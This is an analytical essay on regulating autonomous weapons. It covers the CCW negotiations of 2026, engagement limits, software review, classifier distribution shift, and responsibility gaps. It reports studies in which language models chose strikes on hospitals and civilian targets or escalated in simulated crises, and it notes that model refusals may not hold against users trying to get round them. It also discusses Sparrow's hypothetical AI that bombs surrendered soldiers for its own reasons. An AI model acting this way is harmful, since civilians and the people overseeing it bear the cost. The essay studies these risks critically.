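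Ireland wanted people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defence may leave only seconds, too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC took a middle position, saying that international humanitarian law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon but does require people to control its effects in a specific attack.

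The December draft said states should limit the target types, duration, area and number of engagements of autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement of 1 September, lists all four limits as part of paragraph 36 of the July draft. A proposal the chair circulated for the final session left out the number of engagements, and Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC asked him to restore it. Neither his later summary of the adopted report nor Human Rights Watch's list of deletions mentions the outcome.

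A limit on the number of engagements matters because the other limits do not cap the harm. A sentry gun guarding a narrow strip for an hour could still shoot thirty people. None of the drafts set a figure for any of these limits, and the ICRC pointed out that they contained no maximum area or time. A force could therefore let a weapon operate across a thousand square kilometres for a week and still claim to have limited it. Bangladesh complained that expressions such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional, while Canada argued that the measures should depend on context and that states need not apply all of them together.

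**Changes to mission parameters.** The December draft barred weapons from significantly modifying their own mission parameters. The chair's revision of 3 September used "material" throughout for such changes, because he found terms like "substantially" too ambiguous. Paragraph 36(d) of the final text deals with these parameters. Türkiye put on record that it does not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within parameters that a person has already authorised.

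This clause comes closest to a fixed rule, but it has a gap. If the authorised parameter is "attack tanks" and the weapon's image classifier updates itself during the mission, the weapon could start treating combine harvesters as tanks even though the parameter has not changed. To close the gap, states would have to count the classifier as part of the parameter.

The December draft allowed a built-in mechanism, such as self-destruction, in place of timely deactivation by people, so a weapon with no radio link could meet the deactivation measure with a timer. The ICRC noted that even this wording requires only that users be able to stop the weapon, not that they do so.

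The table compares earlier drafts with the adopted report on the main points that delegations removed or narrowed.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Military targets only | December: restrict use to "military objects" | Absent; gone by July |
| Making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | December: states "shall refrain" | Absent; the chair deleted it on 3 September |
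| Design and development | December: take the prohibitions and measures into account in both | No reference to either |
| Ethical considerations | December: due regard for them | Absent |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | July: a requirement in paragraph 39(c) | Absent |
| Applicable law | December: human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" | "International law applicable in armed conflict", in the chair's summary |

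The chair explained the deletion of the paragraph on manufacture and transfer to delegates on 3 September, according to the United Nations transcript. Some delegates would not accept "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion. Without the paragraph, the limits apply mostly to the force that uses a weapon, and much less to the company or state that sells it.

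Delegates also disagree about the law in the last row. Human Rights Watch thinks the text now covers only IHL. The chair's phrase is wider and follows the preamble of the CCW. A state could argue that human rights law also applies in armed conflict, as Panama did during the talks. This disagreement could determine whether the text offers any guidance for a sentry gun on a quiet border.

Austria complained at a meeting the following week that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been lost, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States in particular. A Lieber Institute commentary published after the session concludes that the report does little more than restate existing IHL. That is mostly fair for the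 prohibitions. The measures on area, time and deactivation are more useful, because IHL requires precautions without specifying these.

### One anti-radar munition and one drone

Suppose an officer wants to launch a munition like the Harpy against air-defence radars on an enemy coast. To anticipate its effects, she needs to know the size of its explosion and who lives near where the radars might be. She chooses a stretch of coast whose inhabitants have left.

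For the target type, she should replace the Harpy's usual rule, which is to attack any radar not on a list of friendly ones. An unknown signal may come from a fishing port. She can instead list the signals of two enemy military radars, so that the munition ignores everything else. Area and time come next. If the risk of a mistaken strike rises in proportion to both, halving the radius of a circular search area cuts the risk to a quarter, and halving the search time cuts it to an eighth:

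(½)² × ½ = ⅛

Each munition can strike only once, but a commander may want to launch twelve. A limit on engagements therefore has to apply to the whole group, because a limit on each munition would restrict very little. A munition may choose its own route around a storm, but it must not add a signal to its target list. If it has no radio link, a timer can make it dive into the sea when its hour is up. The commander could meet all the clauses in this way. Over a city, she would probably fail the first, because she could not anticipate who would be standing beside a mobile radar in the next street.

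Suppose an officer sends a drone into a wood to attack adults carrying rifles. He sets strict limits of one square kilometre, ten minutes and one attack, with locked parameters and a self-destruct timer. These limits reduce the number of people the drone can reach, but they do not ensure that those people are lawful targets. The drone may still kill a farmer guarding his sheep or a wounded soldier who has kept his rifle.

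Under the adopted elements, the drone's legality depends on whether the officer could anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. In a wood that shepherds use, he could not. If hours of surveillance had shown only enemy soldiers in a trench, he might argue that he could, although one of them might surrender before the drone arrived. The elements contain no separate ban, but in August the ICRC asked states to add a paragraph, 35 bis, prohibiting autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person. The drone would then be unlawful over both the wood and the trench. The ICRC's other proposed insertion, which would restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, would still allow the attack on the coastal radars.

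### Reviewing software that changes

A state bound by Article 36 should review a weapon before anyone uses it. For a rifle, reviewers can largely rely on its ammunition, accuracy and purpose. For an autonomous weapon, they also need to know how often the software selects the wrong target, and that rate may change with each update.

Testing a low error rate takes many trials. If a weapon makes no mistake in *n* independent trials, a common statistical rule puts the upper limit on its error rate, with 95% confidence, at about:

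3 / *n*

Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a mistake to show that an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong object less than once in a thousand opportunities. They can run most of these on recorded sensor data or in simulation, then fly a smaller number of real tests to check that the simulation is realistic. The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use.

An update can undo this work, even if it improves the software on average. In an invented test with 1,000 images of camouflaged tanks and 1,000 of tractors, the results might be:

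| Version | Tanks missed | Tractors labelled as tanks | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 100 | 2 | 94.9% |
| New | 20 | 6 | 98.7% |

A buyer who looked at the last column would install the new version, even though it is three times as likely to attack a farmer on a tractor. Reviewers therefore need to repeat the old tests after a change (regression testing) and compare each type of error separately. Directive 3000.09 requires regression testing after software changes.

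Repeating the full legal review after every minor change, such as a correction to a battery display, would be impractical. The December draft called for a new check only if a modification had a significant impact on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Somebody must then decide what is significant, and a small change in a neural network's training data can have a large effect. A state could set the boundary in advance. For example, technicians might add a radar signal from an approved library after automated tests, while any retraining of the classifier would go back to the reviewers. American regulators already do something similar with medical software, approving some planned changes together with the original product.

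If the software learns during a mission, testers never examine the version that fires. The safest arrangement is to freeze the software before launch and retrain it after the mission on the data collected. This is slow for a force that needs to respond to new jamming within days.

A good review also sets conditions of use. If tests show that the classifier fails in snow, the commander's orders should forbid its use in snow. Operators must also be able to see the problem. An article in Just Security argues that interfaces that hide uncertainty make intervention more symbolic than substantive.

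Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the Geneva group in March that the draft's whole section on reviews, testing and training should become the basis for legal rules. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye accepted paragraph 37 of the adopted report, which covers reviews, on the understanding that each state conducts them under its own obligations. The December draft encouraged states to exchange their practices voluntarily but did not require them to publish results, so other states usually have to trust that a review was thorough.

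### Contracts with AI developers

Companies that supply AI models can also restrict their use by contract. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, prohibits their use in fully autonomous weapons that operate without human oversight. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed it to change its terms, as Varella recounts from the campaigners' side. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the most advanced AI systems were not reliable enough for such weapons. The government then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later its competitor OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The agreement's reported wording bars OpenAI's system from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This clause adds no limit beyond the government's own rules, and Directive 3000.09 uses the term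 human judgment, not human control. Anthropic's restriction went further, but a contract binds only its parties, and the department could turn to another supplier.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, its 128 states agreed to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons within two years. The expert group will recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The states did not commit to binding rules, although the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

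Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting treaty negotiations. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty quickly, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Under the consensus rule, one state can block a decision.

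Russia argued in September that IHL already applies fully to these weapons, that nobody has made a convincing case for additional prohibitions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to choose its form. Reuters reported that the United States also prefers national guidelines to international rules and sought flexibility on human judgement. On the last day of the expert talks, Türkiye stated that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty, and that references to control create no new standard and do not require constant human control. It added that the report should not hinder legitimate research and industry or oblige anyone to share source code or training data. Türkiye has its own industry to protect, including the manufacturer of the Kargu-2.

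Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law in its own way. The talks support this point, since delegations that all accept international humanitarian law could not agree on whether it requires human control of the weapon, human control of its effects, or only a judgement before launch. Austria also warned before the conference that another mandate for discussion would settle none of the remaining disputes. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said in November that technology was moving faster than diplomacy, the Los Angeles Times reported. Stop Killer Robots believes the delay puts civilians at risk, and wants to prohibit weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control.

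The argument for flexibility is strong against a rule that somebody must be able to intervene at every moment, because that rule would make some missile defences useless. It is much weaker against the ICRC's proposed ban, which would not prohibit Phalanx or the Harpy. Opponents of that ban must instead argue that attacks on people by autonomous weapons are worth allowing. Russia's claim about reduced harm would support that argument if tests or combat records backed it up, but Russia offered no such evidence in its September statement.

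The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before, in a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee. The assembly can vote, so a single state cannot block a decision there. Supporters of a treaty could also use the CCW's own procedures. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had noted in August that states could make a formal proposal if they failed to agree on a mandate. Article 8 of the convention lets any party propose a new protocol, and a conference must meet to consider it if a majority agrees. By September, 70 of the 128 parties already supported negotiations. The conference would still be expected to adopt a protocol by consensus.

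The remaining option is to negotiate outside the CCW, as supporters of a complete ban on anti-personnel mines did in 1996 and 1997. They quickly obtained a much stricter treaty than the CCW's amended protocol, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

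## The objection that rules cannot anticipate war

Even if states agree on limits for autonomous weapons, people will have written those limits before the attacks they govern. Critics see this as a basic flaw, because war keeps producing situations that nobody thought of. Their argument runs as follows:

1. IHL consists largely of standards, such as "excessive" and "feasible", which need judgement in each case.
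2. No finite set of rules settles every case under a standard.
3. A machine cannot recognise when its rules have run out, meaning that they give no answer or the wrong one.
4. A weapon governed by fixed rules will therefore sometimes attack unlawfully.

The description of IHL is accurate for the law on attacks, although some weapons rarely raise hard cases under it. A torpedo that hunts enemy submarines in deep water, for example, raises few questions about whether civilian harm would be excessive. The other two premises need more examination.

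### Hart's park

*The Concept of Law* (1961), by the British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, contains the best-known defence of the claim that a finite set of rules cannot anticipate every case. Hart imagines a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and a dictionary will not settle the question. Hart calls this uncertainty in general words their "open texture".

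He gives two reasons for it. Lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, so they have not decided what they would want in the cases they did not foresee. The people who banned vehicles from the park wanted quiet, but they never had to weigh quiet against a child's pleasure until someone arrived with a toy car. Whoever decides that case has to make the choice, because the rule does not settle it.

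The diplomats who wrote "direct part in hostilities" into Additional Protocol I in 1977 never had to consider a teenager who reports passing tanks through a phone app. Lawyers could add a rule that such reports count as direct participation, but they would then have to decide whether a photograph of the tanks, posted for friends, is a report. Hart points out that rules for interpreting other rules also use general words, so they have the same open texture.

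A long enough table of rules could in principle assign an answer to every reading a machine's sensors can produce, because the number of different readings is finite. But somebody would have to know the right answers, and some readings have no single right answer. A farmer guarding sheep and a fighter on his way to an ambush, for example, can look the same to a camera.

Engineers have run into the same problem. Nallur calls a system "ethically complete" if it can act ethically in every situation, including those its designer did not anticipate, and doubts that rules chosen in advance can achieve this. An early governor based on formal logic had trouble with even simple contradictions between its rules.

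Soldiers also follow rules whose words have an open texture, but they can notice that a case is odd, think about what the rule is for, or ask someone. The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that a machine cannot recognise when its rules do not cover a case, and this claim is only partly true. A program can easily detect that none of its rules applies, and Arkin's governor holds fire when that happens.

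It is much harder to detect a case that meets every condition of a rule but that the people who wrote the rule would have excluded. The American legal scholar Lon Fuller put such a case to Hart in 1958, in which a group wants to mount a working army truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but the ban on vehicles in the park was hardly meant for it. Some towns have an old tank on a plinth. If a weapon has a rule to attack tanks inside a certain area, the memorial could match the rule in shape and location, and nothing in the weapon's rules would indicate a problem.

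The objection's conclusion is also slightly too strong. A weapon that destroys the memorial and kills a couple eating lunch on its steps has killed civilians, but whether anyone broke the law depends on what the people who launched it knew and could feasibly have checked. The premises support the weaker conclusion that the weapon will sometimes attack people and objects the law protects. How often this happens depends on what the weapon does in doubtful cases.

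### Holding fire in every doubtful case

Programmers can make a weapon hold fire unless every condition is clearly met. Such a weapon would not fire at the teenager with the phone, so the rule does not have to settle whether she is a lawful target. Hart's account supports this reply, because he thinks general words have clear cases as well as doubtful ones. An enemy destroyer launching missiles, for example, is a military objective on any reading. The military disadvantage, as with any cautious rule, is that the weapon may hold fire on lawful targets.

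A veto is most dependable when it tests something a machine can measure. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes research drones that a large language model (LLM), the type of software behind chatbots, can fly by sending commands through a server that checks them against fixed rules. During one flight, the server rejected a target 30 metres outside a virtual fence, and the drone held its position and landed normally. The check compares coordinates, so it works regardless of how the LLM arrived at the command.

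*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a more ambitious veto for armed forces. A legal officer would review the rules of engagement and the commander's intent, written as clauses a computer can execute, and a "legal interlock" would apply those clauses before a system acts. For some kinds of attack, several designated officers' separate interlocks would all have to give permission, so that one compromised component could not authorise force. The paper describes this as applying the commander's judgement to each engagement at machine speed, but the system would be applying a judgement the commander made earlier, which is the problem Hart described. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to a later paper.

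The veto works well where there are few civilians and only a few, distinctive kinds of target. The standard example is a ship's defence gun at sea, because a rule restricted to clear cases still covers most of what the gun needs to shoot. In a town, the same rule would exclude nearly every target.

A rule that lets a robot fire only when set conditions are met fails if a false reading satisfies all of them. The British Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003 met the computer's criteria for a missile. Extra interlocks would not have helped if they had all relied on the same classification.

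Holding fire can also get people killed. Suppose a hundred attack drones are flying towards a city while an airliner carrying 150 people is in the area, and each drone that gets through kills two people on average. The table uses invented figures to compare two rules for the city's air defence.

| Rule | Drones that get through | Expected deaths in the city | Chance of hitting the airliner | Expected deaths on the airliner |
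|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire only if nearly certain | 10 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.015 |
| Fire if probably a drone | 2 | 4 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 |

The cautious rule protects the airliner much better, but about 20 people are likely to die under it, compared with five or six under the looser one. Holding fire is therefore not always the safe default in defence. When a weapon is searching for targets to attack, holding fire seldom leads to deaths so directly, although an enemy gun left intact may kill soldiers the next day.

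Commanders are also likely to loosen a rule that makes them lose battles, since people can change a fixed rule even though the machine cannot. The Israeli military reportedly raised its limits on civilian deaths within hours of the attack of October 2023. Forces can also weaken the offices that would resist such changes. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from roughly 40 staff in January 2025 to nine at the end of that year. A force can make rules harder to loosen by requiring a senior officer's approval and recording each change, but neither measure restrains the most senior commanders.

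### "Vehicle: tank, 0.97"

Suppose a weapon may fire only if an object is labelled "tank" with a confidence of at least 0.95, is inside the approved area, and has no detected person within 50 metres. Engineers can prove that the control program never fires when any of these conditions is false. But the label and confidence come from a neural network that learned to label images from examples, and nobody can verify the network in the same way.

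One obstacle is the number of possible inputs. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Mathematicians can reason about whole groups of images at once, such as all those that differ only slightly from a given photograph, but they would still need a definition of a tank in terms of pixels to check a network's answers. Engineers train networks because no one can write that definition.

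The confidence figure is also easy to misread. A typical network gives every label on its list a score *z*, then converts the scores to shares that add up to 1:

Confidence in a label = e^*z* for that label / sum of e^*z* for all labels

Scores of 5 for "tank", 1 for "lorry" and 0.5 for "car" have exponentials of 148.4, 2.7 and 1.6, so the share for "tank" is 148.4 / (148.4 + 2.7 + 1.6), or 0.97. The total is divided only among the labels on the list, with no share left for an object that is not on it.

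Engineers might train the network on pictures of tanks, lorries and cars from an army training ground, and a force might then use it over farmland at harvest time. A combine harvester is large and boxy, raises dust, and has a long unloading pipe that can stick out like a gun barrel, so it might well get the scores above. If it does, and dust hides the driver in the cab, the harvester meets every condition and the weapon fires.

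Engineers call this change between training and use **distribution shift**. On the training ground, perhaps 97 of every 100 objects with a confidence of 0.97 were tanks. Over the farmland, it might be only 60, but the weapon still receives a confidence of 0.97. A network is overconfident when its confidence is higher than the share of its answers that are right. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern image classifiers tend to be overconfident even on pictures similar to their training data.

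Engineers can add harvesters to the training pictures, but only if someone thinks of harvesters first, and the next problem may be a different object, such as a fairground ride. A more general remedy is a second program that raises an alarm when an image looks unlike the training data. This program is meant to detect cases the machine's rules do not cover, and it catches many strange inputs. However, engineers also tune the alarm on examples, so it can miss a new object that resembles an old one.

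### Whether language models can apply the law

A force could let a learned system judge each case instead of translating the law into conditions. Companies train LLMs on vast amounts of text, including treaties and military manuals, so a model might handle a case that no programmer had listed. Researchers have tested this with questions and simulations rather than weapons, and the results get worse as the tasks become more realistic.

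Models do best at refusing openly unlawful requests. Mavi, Găitan and Coronado (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models 322 prompts that violated rules of customary IHL, such as a request for ways to disguise fighters as civilians. Refusal rates ranged from 88.8% (Mistral Large) to 100% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet). More complex prompts that used technical language or asked for code exposed weaknesses. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) calls the refusals encouraging but fragile, since they might not persist over a long exchange or against a user trying to get round them. In a real operation, an officer would ask for a strike on a building without mentioning that it was a hospital, so the request would not be openly unlawful.

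Models also score well when tested on the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) turned American documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics into 519 multiple-choice questions. Average scores ranged from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o. One question describes a target of "significant" military value whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly by repeating this standard, without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive.

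In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether models can apply the law. They built 136 scenarios from conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models for a course of action. The scenarios included legal problems such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. Military lawyers wrote checklists, which three LLMs used to judge the answers.

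| Model | Compliant decisions | Legal constraints identified | Compliant decisions after 4-bit compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% | not tested |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% | not tested |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% | not tested |
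| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% | 14.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 25.4% | 7.5% |

The three models at the bottom are small enough to run on a laptop. Compression stores a model's numbers with less precision so that the model needs less memory. These rows matter most for autonomous weapons, because a drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a large model in a data centre. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals or civilian areas without mentioning that the law protects them. They were also slow, averaging 17 to 31 seconds per decision.

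Li and colleagues conclude that most violations occurred because the model failed to identify a legal constraint that applied, not because it ignored one it had identified. This would support the premise that machines cannot tell when a case needs different treatment. But the evidence is a correlation between two of the columns, and larger models may simply do better on both. The scores also need some caution because the three judges, GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, were among the models tested. Another reason for caution is that the checklists turn proportionality into items that a judge can tick, which replaces the standard with rules before the test begins.

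Longer simulations reveal errors that single questions miss. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises. In each, one model played six nations for 14 turns, choosing up to three actions for each nation per turn from a menu of 30. The menu included strikes on a hospital, a refugee camp and a residential city. Gemini-2.5 chose at least one strike on a civilian target in 16.7% of its runs, GPT-4o in about a third and LLaMA-3.1 in 66.7%. The average casualties that the simulation assigned to strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in early turns to 27.7 in late ones.

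The models were playing governments, not controlling weapons, and listing a hospital as a target may encourage a model to choose it. Newer models have since overtaken them. But even a low rate of civilian strikes adds up in any system that makes many decisions. A run allowed up to 252 actions, and LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes, which is under 1.5% of that maximum. A model can therefore give an acceptable answer nearly every time and still be likely to attack civilians at some point in a campaign.

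Given these results, LLMs are a poor substitute for a veto. A model could still operate subject to one, as in the drone experiment, or serve as an extra check that can only stop an attack. If a model serving as an extra check missed a hospital, the weapon would be no more dangerous than it was without the model, as long as people had not relaxed the other checks because they trusted it.

### Enemies who learn the rules

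In war, unlike in the park, some of the people affected by the rule are trying to defeat it. During the 1999 Kosovo war, Yugoslav air-defence crews kept their radars switched off for much of the time, which protected them from anti-radar missiles. If a machine's conditions are fixed, an enemy can study them.

Enemies can also attack the recognition software. Paul Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* describes how DARPA engineers trained a system to detect people by having US Marines walk around it for days. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, some by somersaulting, two by hiding under a cardboard box, and one by dressing as a fir tree. The system had learned what walking people look like. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how easily an enemy can deliberately create a distribution shift.

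When an enemy avoids detection, the weapon's owner loses a target. Civilians are in more danger when an enemy exploits the rules that protect them. If a weapon never fires within 200 metres of a hospital, an enemy can park rocket launchers 150 metres away. If it holds fire whenever civilians are close, an enemy may force civilians to stand beside the launchers. Additional Protocol I prohibits using human shields, but it also provides that the enemy's violation does not release the attacker from its own duties towards those civilians. Deleting the rule would therefore not solve the problem. A commander who decides case by case has more options, since an attack on the launchers might be lawful if it would leave the hospital unharmed.

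A force can keep its rules secret to prevent an enemy from exploiting them, but the enemy can discover them by capturing a weapon or testing it. Suppose a gun fires at any drone that comes within a secret distance, between 0 and 1,024 metres. The enemy sends a drone to 512 metres. If the gun fires, the next drone stops at 768 metres. If not, the next one flies in to 256. Each flight halves the remaining range, so ten flights find the distance to within about a metre. Secrecy can also harm the people whom the rule protects. Soldiers need to know how to surrender to a machine, and farmers how far to stay from its fence. A force could publish those rules and conceal only the thresholds that matter for fighting.

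It could also vary the thresholds. If the gun picks a new distance at random for each approach, an enemy can no longer learn it from ten flights. The safety distance around the hospital could likewise vary from 200 to 400 metres, so that an enemy at 250 metres could not count on protection. But every value in the range has to be lawful and tested, and the launchers at 150 metres remain safe because they are always within the safety distance.

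### When automated systems fight each other

An enemy's automated weapons can also produce situations that neither side's programmers foresaw. Suppose two states guard a border with armed drones, and both use the rule "if enemy drones enter the zone, send twice as many". A gust of wind blows one drone across. The other side sends two, which draw four in reply. The fifth reply is 32 drones, which brings the total in the air to 63. If each reply takes 20 seconds, this takes less than two minutes. When each side multiplies the last move by *k*, the number of drones in reply *n* is:

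*k*^*n*

The exchange grows if *k* is above 1 and fades out if it is below 1. Every shot might satisfy the tests of distinction and proportionality, since the drones are military objectives and the border strip may be empty. Those tests govern how a force attacks and were not designed to stop a war from starting, so both machines could obey their rules throughout the exchange.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the extreme version a "flash war", after the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading programs drove American share prices down within minutes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that systems that have each passed thorough tests could still cause a catastrophe together. The comparison with the crash helps explain how a flash war could happen, but it is little help in judging how likely one is. The market began to recover in 2010 after an exchange automatically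 paused trading in a key contract for five seconds, whereas two armies have no equivalent institution that can pause them both.

Experiments with LLMs offer some evidence about interaction at the level of governments. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) simulated eight nations, with the same model running all eight in each simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that all five models in that study showed initial escalation, and warns that nobody has a method for verifying whether an advanced model will escalate catastrophically in military use.

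Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games with 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, and the simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. Only the side that had chosen the action was told this was an accident. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance, and no model ever chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. Text games about nuclear crises cannot show how two batteries of border drones would behave, but these games do show how much a change of setting can matter. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games but 75% of those with a deadline, so a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged it.

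Armed forces can test their weapons against copies of them or against officers who play the enemy, but not against software that the enemy keeps secret and may change overnight. Shoker and Dorsey argue that even a force's own side is hard to test piece by piece, because a model that does well on a fixed set of questions may perform differently when operators must process thousands of its outputs under pressure. They want tests of the whole system, including the operators, the command structure and the pace of work. Such tests would have a better chance of revealing a loop like the one at the border if someone played the other side with its own automated rules.

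The remaining safeguard is for a person to recall the robots. In the drone project, a radio kill switch that did not depend on the language model or the server worked on both real aircraft. But a switch helps only if somebody presses it in time and the signal gets through. An operator at the border might still be working out what the first two drones were doing when the 32 drones of the fifth reply took off.

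A fixed limit on engagements can give the operator that time. The border system could stop after sending four drones and wait for a person to release more. The other side might still send eight, but the exchange would then end, even if that side had no such limit. If the attack were real, the post would be undefended until someone responded. Commanders would therefore want to set the limit above the largest attack they expect, and the higher they set it, the larger an accidental exchange could become before a person had to approve further launches.

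## The objections from responsibility and human dignity

Some philosophers and lawyers would oppose using an autonomous weapon even if it never broke its rules, held fire in every doubtful case and recognised surrender as well as a careful soldier does. They argue that nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths it caused, or that a machine should not select people to kill, however accurate it is.

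### Sparrow's argument about responsibility

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, starts from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He regards this as the least that people owe their enemies, because killing them when nobody will answer for their deaths treats them like vermin. He adds that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

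He then imagines an aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nothing has malfunctioned. The AI has reasons of its own, such as the cost of guarding prisoners or revenge for destroyed robots. Sparrow rules out each candidate for blame in turn:

- **The programmers** are responsible if they were negligent. But they may have warned the buyer that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it may also make choices that they could neither predict nor control. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
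- **The commander** accepts a risk by sending the machine into action, as an officer does by firing artillery. But the more the machine chooses its own targets, the less its orders determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the person who gave them.
- **The machine** could be responsible only if people could punish it. Sparrow thinks this requires suffering that others would take seriously, so that they would feel they had wronged the machine if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and there would be no point in sending it to die in place of a soldier.

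Sparrow concludes that using an armed autonomous robot is unfair either to its victims or to an officer who takes the blame for something she did not control. He compares the robot to a child soldier, who makes decisions but does not understand them well enough to deserve blame.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite lesson from child soldiers. They hold Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, responsible for killings by the children his group abducted and armed. Anyone who gives a weapon to someone not competent to use it is at least negligent, and they think the same of a commander who releases a nearly autonomous robot. This is a good answer when the commander should have known the machine was not competent, but it is less helpful if the machine had passed every reasonable test.

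The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* instead disputes the last step, arguing that future military robots could deserve blame. Even if that is right, the argument does not apply to a sentry gun.

### Whether fixed rules close the gap

Sparrow's objection concerns machines that form and revise their own goals. He accepts that existing autonomous weapons are like other long-range weapons that may go astray. A munition that attacks vehicles matching a fixed profile does not set its own goals. People chose the profile and the area, so its attacks are much easier to trace back to them.

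Even with fixed rules, some attacks may be unpredictable. If the rules rely on a neural network to identify tanks, its mistakes may surprise everyone involved. *Warfare* considers the person who deployed a weapon a better candidate for blame than the weapon itself, but finds the argument for a responsibility gap strongest when machines behave unpredictably.

Sparrow objects that nobody who uses anti-personnel mines takes responsibility for deciding who dies, even though a mine follows about the simplest fixed rule possible. By that standard, a completely predictable rule can still leave a gap in responsibility. An officer who sends a munition against soldiers she has watched in a trench has made a decision about those soldiers, but if she releases the same munition over a whole district, she has decided only what sort of person it will kill.

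Arkin answers the objection by assigning responsibility beforehand, through the responsibility advisor, where an operator types their name to accept a mission. He also lists clear assignment of responsibility among the unsolved problems. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person of sufficiently high standing sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, looks to the military chain of command, which already divides responsibility among people at different levels.

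These arrangements would give the relatives someone to question, and an official who could be made to resign. But a person does not become guilty by agreeing to answer for something. A transport minister may resign after a train crash that she could not have prevented, but her resignation would not justify sending her to prison.

### Guilt and compensation in law

Crootof (2016) explains in *War Torts* that a person commits a war crime only by acting wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. Acting recklessly means accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary carelessness is not enough. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. The accused must have meant to cause a consequence, such as a death, or been aware that it would happen in the ordinary course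 of events.

Someone who programs a weapon to kill civilians can be guilty of a war crime. On Crootof's account, an officer can also be guilty of one by recklessly releasing a weapon in a city when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Her "hard case" is a machine that does what looks like a war crime although nobody acted intentionally or recklessly.

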